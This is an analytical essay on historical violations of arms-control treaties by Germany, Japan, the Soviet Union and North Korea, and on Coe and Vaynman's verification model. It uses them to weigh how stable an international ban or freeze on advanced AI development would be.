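Past violations of arms bans are the closest thing to direct evidence of what a state gains by breaking one. Germany and the Soviet Union cheated in secret, while Japan and North Korea cheated for a time and then openly withdrew from their treaties. The table shows when each state began the prohibited work and when other governments had good evidence of it.

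| Violator | What the rule forbade | Work began | Others had good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Tanks, military aircraft, submarines, poison gas | 1920 | By 1925 |
| Japan | Battleships above 35,000 tons | 1934, with the first designs | 1944 |
| Soviet Union | Biological weapons | 1972 | 1989 |
| North Korea | Nuclear weapons | About 1989 | 1992 |

### Germany under the Versailles limits

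The 1919 Treaty of Versailles cut Germany's army to 100,000 men and gave Allied inspectors access to any place at any time. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, counts 33,381 inspections before the inspectors left in early 1927. By 1922 Germany had destroyed almost 6 million rifles and more than 13,000 aircraft. Threats also worked for a while. Germany disarmed visibly faster after the Allies warned in 1921 that they would occupy the Ruhr, its industrial heartland.

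The German army moved the work it most wanted to protect to the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go. *Sowing the Wind*, by the historian Ian Johnson in War on the Rocks, describes four secret bases there. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers passed through a flying school at Lipetsk, and engineers at Kazan tested prototypes that led to most of the tanks Germany built in the Second World War.

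The Allies knew that Germany was cheating. In June 1925 their inspectors publicly accused it of hiding weapons and giving young people military training, according to the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925). In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed Germany's arms trade with the Soviet Union. The Allies still withdrew the inspectors two months later, because they wanted better relations with Germany and disagreed about how hard to press it. Dodge and Hochberg use this case to argue that catching a violator achieves little if nobody is willing to act.

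Historians disagree about how much the cheating helped. Tanner calculates that even if Germany had mobilised everyone it had trained illegally, its forces would have been smaller than France's active army and would have had no heavy weapons. Johnson thinks Hitler could not have launched his wars without the work in Russia. Both can be right, because the secret programme produced designs and experts but few weapons. It was also cheap, since Germany built small numbers of prototypes while other countries paid for large forces that soon became outdated. Germany began mass production later and did it openly. Hitler announced conscription in March 1935, which left the other powers more than four years to respond before the war.

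Germany then conquered much of Europe, but by 1945 it had lost all its gains. A state that broke an AI ban could likewise begin with small hidden experiments and move to a large open effort later. The German case is weaker evidence about motives. Versailles disarmed only the losers, so Germany got no restraint from its rivals in return and had little reason to want the treaty to survive.

### Japan and the battleship limits

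The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and aircraft carriers, and set American, British and Japanese battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers considered the ratio an insult. But Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in the treaty because it also kept the United States from building the much larger fleet it could afford, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains.

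Japan cheated in small ways, such as building heavy cruisers at least 1,000 tons over the limit. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, told Washington that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. In January 1936 a Japanese spokesman said his country did not expect a building race, according to the newspaper report *Naval Policy*. By then the Japanese navy had been working for more than a year on designs for the *Yamato* class, the largest battleships ever built.

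American intelligence officers did not have a good idea of the ships' size until early 1944, according to NavWeaps, a naval history website. But the ships achieved almost nothing. HistoryNet reports that neither fired its guns in combat until October 1944, and American aircraft had sunk both by the following April.

Japan did much better with weapons that the treaties barely limited. Kuehn (2023), in *Lying to Ourselves*, credits Japan's early victories to hard training and also praises its long-range torpedoes. The United States had failed to build many of the ships the treaties allowed, so by 1930 Japan had nearly caught up in submarines and active destroyers. A country that complies with a ban can therefore lose ground by not using what the ban permits.

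Once the limits were gone, the United States could outbuild Japan because its economy was larger. In 1940 Congress authorised a fleet several times the size of Japan's, due in 1943. Also in 1940, Admiral Yamamoto told Japan's prime minister that he could promise a tough fight for six months but had "absolutely no confidence" about a war of two or three years. American analysts had misjudged Japanese technology and tactics, but *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* finds that they were right on the most important point, that Japan's industry could not sustain a long war.

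### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspections, because American and Soviet negotiators removed them from Britain's draft (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Soviet leaders had approved a huge expansion of their own biological weapons programme a few months before they signed.

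The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* puts its peak staff at 25,000 to 32,000. Its reserve factories could have started making thousands of tons of disease agents within a year of an order. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. American analysts doubted this, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, but good evidence came only when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989.

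The United States and Britain did not punish the Soviet Union even then. They raised the matter privately up to 15 times in 1990 and 1991, partly because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, who was losing his hold on power. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the arms control process. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Soviet documents prove he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992 but left the responsible officers in their jobs.

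Two decades of Soviet cheating brought almost no military advantage. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents, but the stockpile contained only older, unmodified strains. The bombers meant to carry them could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, and the United States could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. Leitenberg never found out what the weapons were for. A presentation from his research centre, CISSM (2013), suggests that some of the scientists who proposed the expansion mainly wanted money for molecular genetics. A government may therefore break a ban because a powerful group inside it benefits, even if it expects no decisive advantage.

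Soviet officers also lied to their own leaders. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing destroying the stockpiles, but the military delayed it until 1989. The German army had also hidden much of its work in Russia from its own government. Game-theoretic models that treat a state as one player leave out this problem. A president could sincerely comply with an AI ban while a military laboratory broke it.

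### North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Within months, the inspectors found that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in March 1993, suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, and agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors.

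The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea gave one day, claiming it had served the rest in 1993. It tested its first bomb in October 2006, and by the mid-2020s outside estimates put its arsenal at around 50 warheads.

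Other countries had 14 years to act between the first good evidence of North Korea's nuclear weapons program and its first test, far longer than most forecasts would allow for an AI project. They used inspections, aid and threats during that time, and imposed heavy sanctions afterwards. They did not use force, partly because of the danger to Seoul.

Of the four violators, only North Korea got what it wanted and kept it. It has a deterrent but cannot dominate its neighbours, and its people are very poor. A weak state may still think that outcome worthwhile. Some governments might likewise break an AI ban for protection, even with no hope of overtaking the United States or China.

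### Why arms control is rare

Arming is expensive, and two rivals could often get the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limits. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom do so because inspectors would learn too much. Inspections could remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation, but states refuse them because someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

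In their model, one state can arm and another watches. In each period an attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state keeps to a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

S is the value that the deal creates for the two states together. The watcher can offer it as a reward and withdraw it on discovering cheating. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than under punishment. Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and *k* is 2. If the attempt has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the watcher must be able to detect it at least 33 percent of the time. If the chance is 20 percent, the watcher must be able to detect it at least 88 percent of the time. Halving G to 50 would lower that second figure to 25 percent.

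This sets a minimum level of inspection. The maximum is the point at which the inspecting state has learned so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible.

If inspection revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible in this model, however decisive the weapon. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would see a violation at once and respond as fast as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. This seriously challenges the claim that a decisive advantage makes any AI ban unstable. But the challenge is weaker if complying states dismantle their own AI programmes, because they would then respond more slowly than if they had never signed.

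Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman cite research in Iraqi records that found no support for the common belief that Saddam wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had such weapons.

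Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships because spies and reporters could watch them being built for years. They could not agree to limit aircraft or armies. Civilian factories could switch to military production, so limits would have required inspections, and Britain feared inspectors would discover how weak its forces were. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by satellite.

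The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspection could have prevented, since rivals also had political reasons to arm. The study's best evidence is the contrast between battleships and aircraft, because the same governments negotiated over both in the same years and agreed only on battleships, where they needed no inspectors.

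Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, so that nobody had to tell the two apart. Compliance would have been easy to check, but the economic cost would have been enormous. A limit on all large AI training runs follows the same logic at a lower economic cost, because it lets people keep most of the AI they already have.

### A ban that held for two decades

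In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles of that range. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The treaty held for about 20 years, and the United States left it in 2019.

Inspection made the treaty possible, because the missiles moved on trucks, often at night, and satellites could not count them reliably. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, until its own officials realised that Soviet inspectors could then visit America's most secret factories. The final treaty allowed far less access. At one Soviet factory that made both banned and permitted missiles, a sensor checked whether each missile leaving the gate was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union might still have hidden some violations,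 but both governments thought the checks were good enough.

Soviet leaders had also changed their minds, concluding that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman argues more generally in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by political change can make arms control possible.

Inspection is only part of the explanation, because the missiles were also fairly easy to give up. Each country could hit the same targets from submarines, aircraft or longer-range launchers, so a country that cheated would have gained little. Fear of retaliation also helped, since American missiles in Europe could have reached Soviet territory within minutes if the treaty had collapsed.

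Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile later that decade, which Russia denies. The timing suggests that inspections had mattered, but inspectors visited only agreed sites and might have missed the new missile anyway. The banned missiles had also become more valuable to Russia, because neighbours not bound by the treaty were acquiring them. The closest AI equivalent is a freeze, under which existing models can still do much of what a defector's AI would do. This would help a ban hold, unless the prohibited AI became far more useful than the legal kind.

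### How far the comparison holds

These cases probably understate the temptation to break an AI ban. Prohibited AI could be valuable to hospitals and businesses as well as armies, whereas a secret germ factory earned the Soviet Union nothing. The banned weapons also could not design better versions of themselves, so Japan's rivals only had to outbuild the battleship *Yamato*, and they had time to do so. The Soviet lag in computing is a closer parallel in some respects, but it did not result from a ban.

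The cases may also overstate the temptation to break a ban, because none of the violators had to fear that succeeding would destroy them. After the Sverdlovsk leak, the nearest example of a weapon harming its own makers, the Soviet government covered up the deaths and continued the programme for another decade. But the leak threatened only one district of a city, and the leaders in Moscow were safe. If they had believed that an accident could kill them too, they might have decided differently. The four cases are therefore better evidence about a broad ban or a freeze than about a halt on superintelligence.

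None of the violators was the world's strongest power, either. Germany and Japan lost to countries with larger economies, and the Soviet Union was always poorer than the United States. Their failures are a warning to a weaker state that hopes to overtake the leaders by cheating, but we can learn much less from them about what would happen if the United States broke a ban while everyone else complied.

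If Coe and Vaynman are right, governments mostly sign arms agreements when they can verify compliance or when a violation would do them little harm. They never banned the weapons they most wanted, so the success of treaties like the INF Treaty is a poor guide to how a ban on something as valuable as advanced AI would fare.

The record also leaves out undiscovered violations. Without a defector, the Biological Weapons Convention might have seemed a complete success for much longer. Undiscovered violations probably did not give any state a decisive advantage, because a state that used such an advantage would reveal it. But some may have produced weapons that states still hold in reserve, and nobody knows how often states have cheated without being caught.
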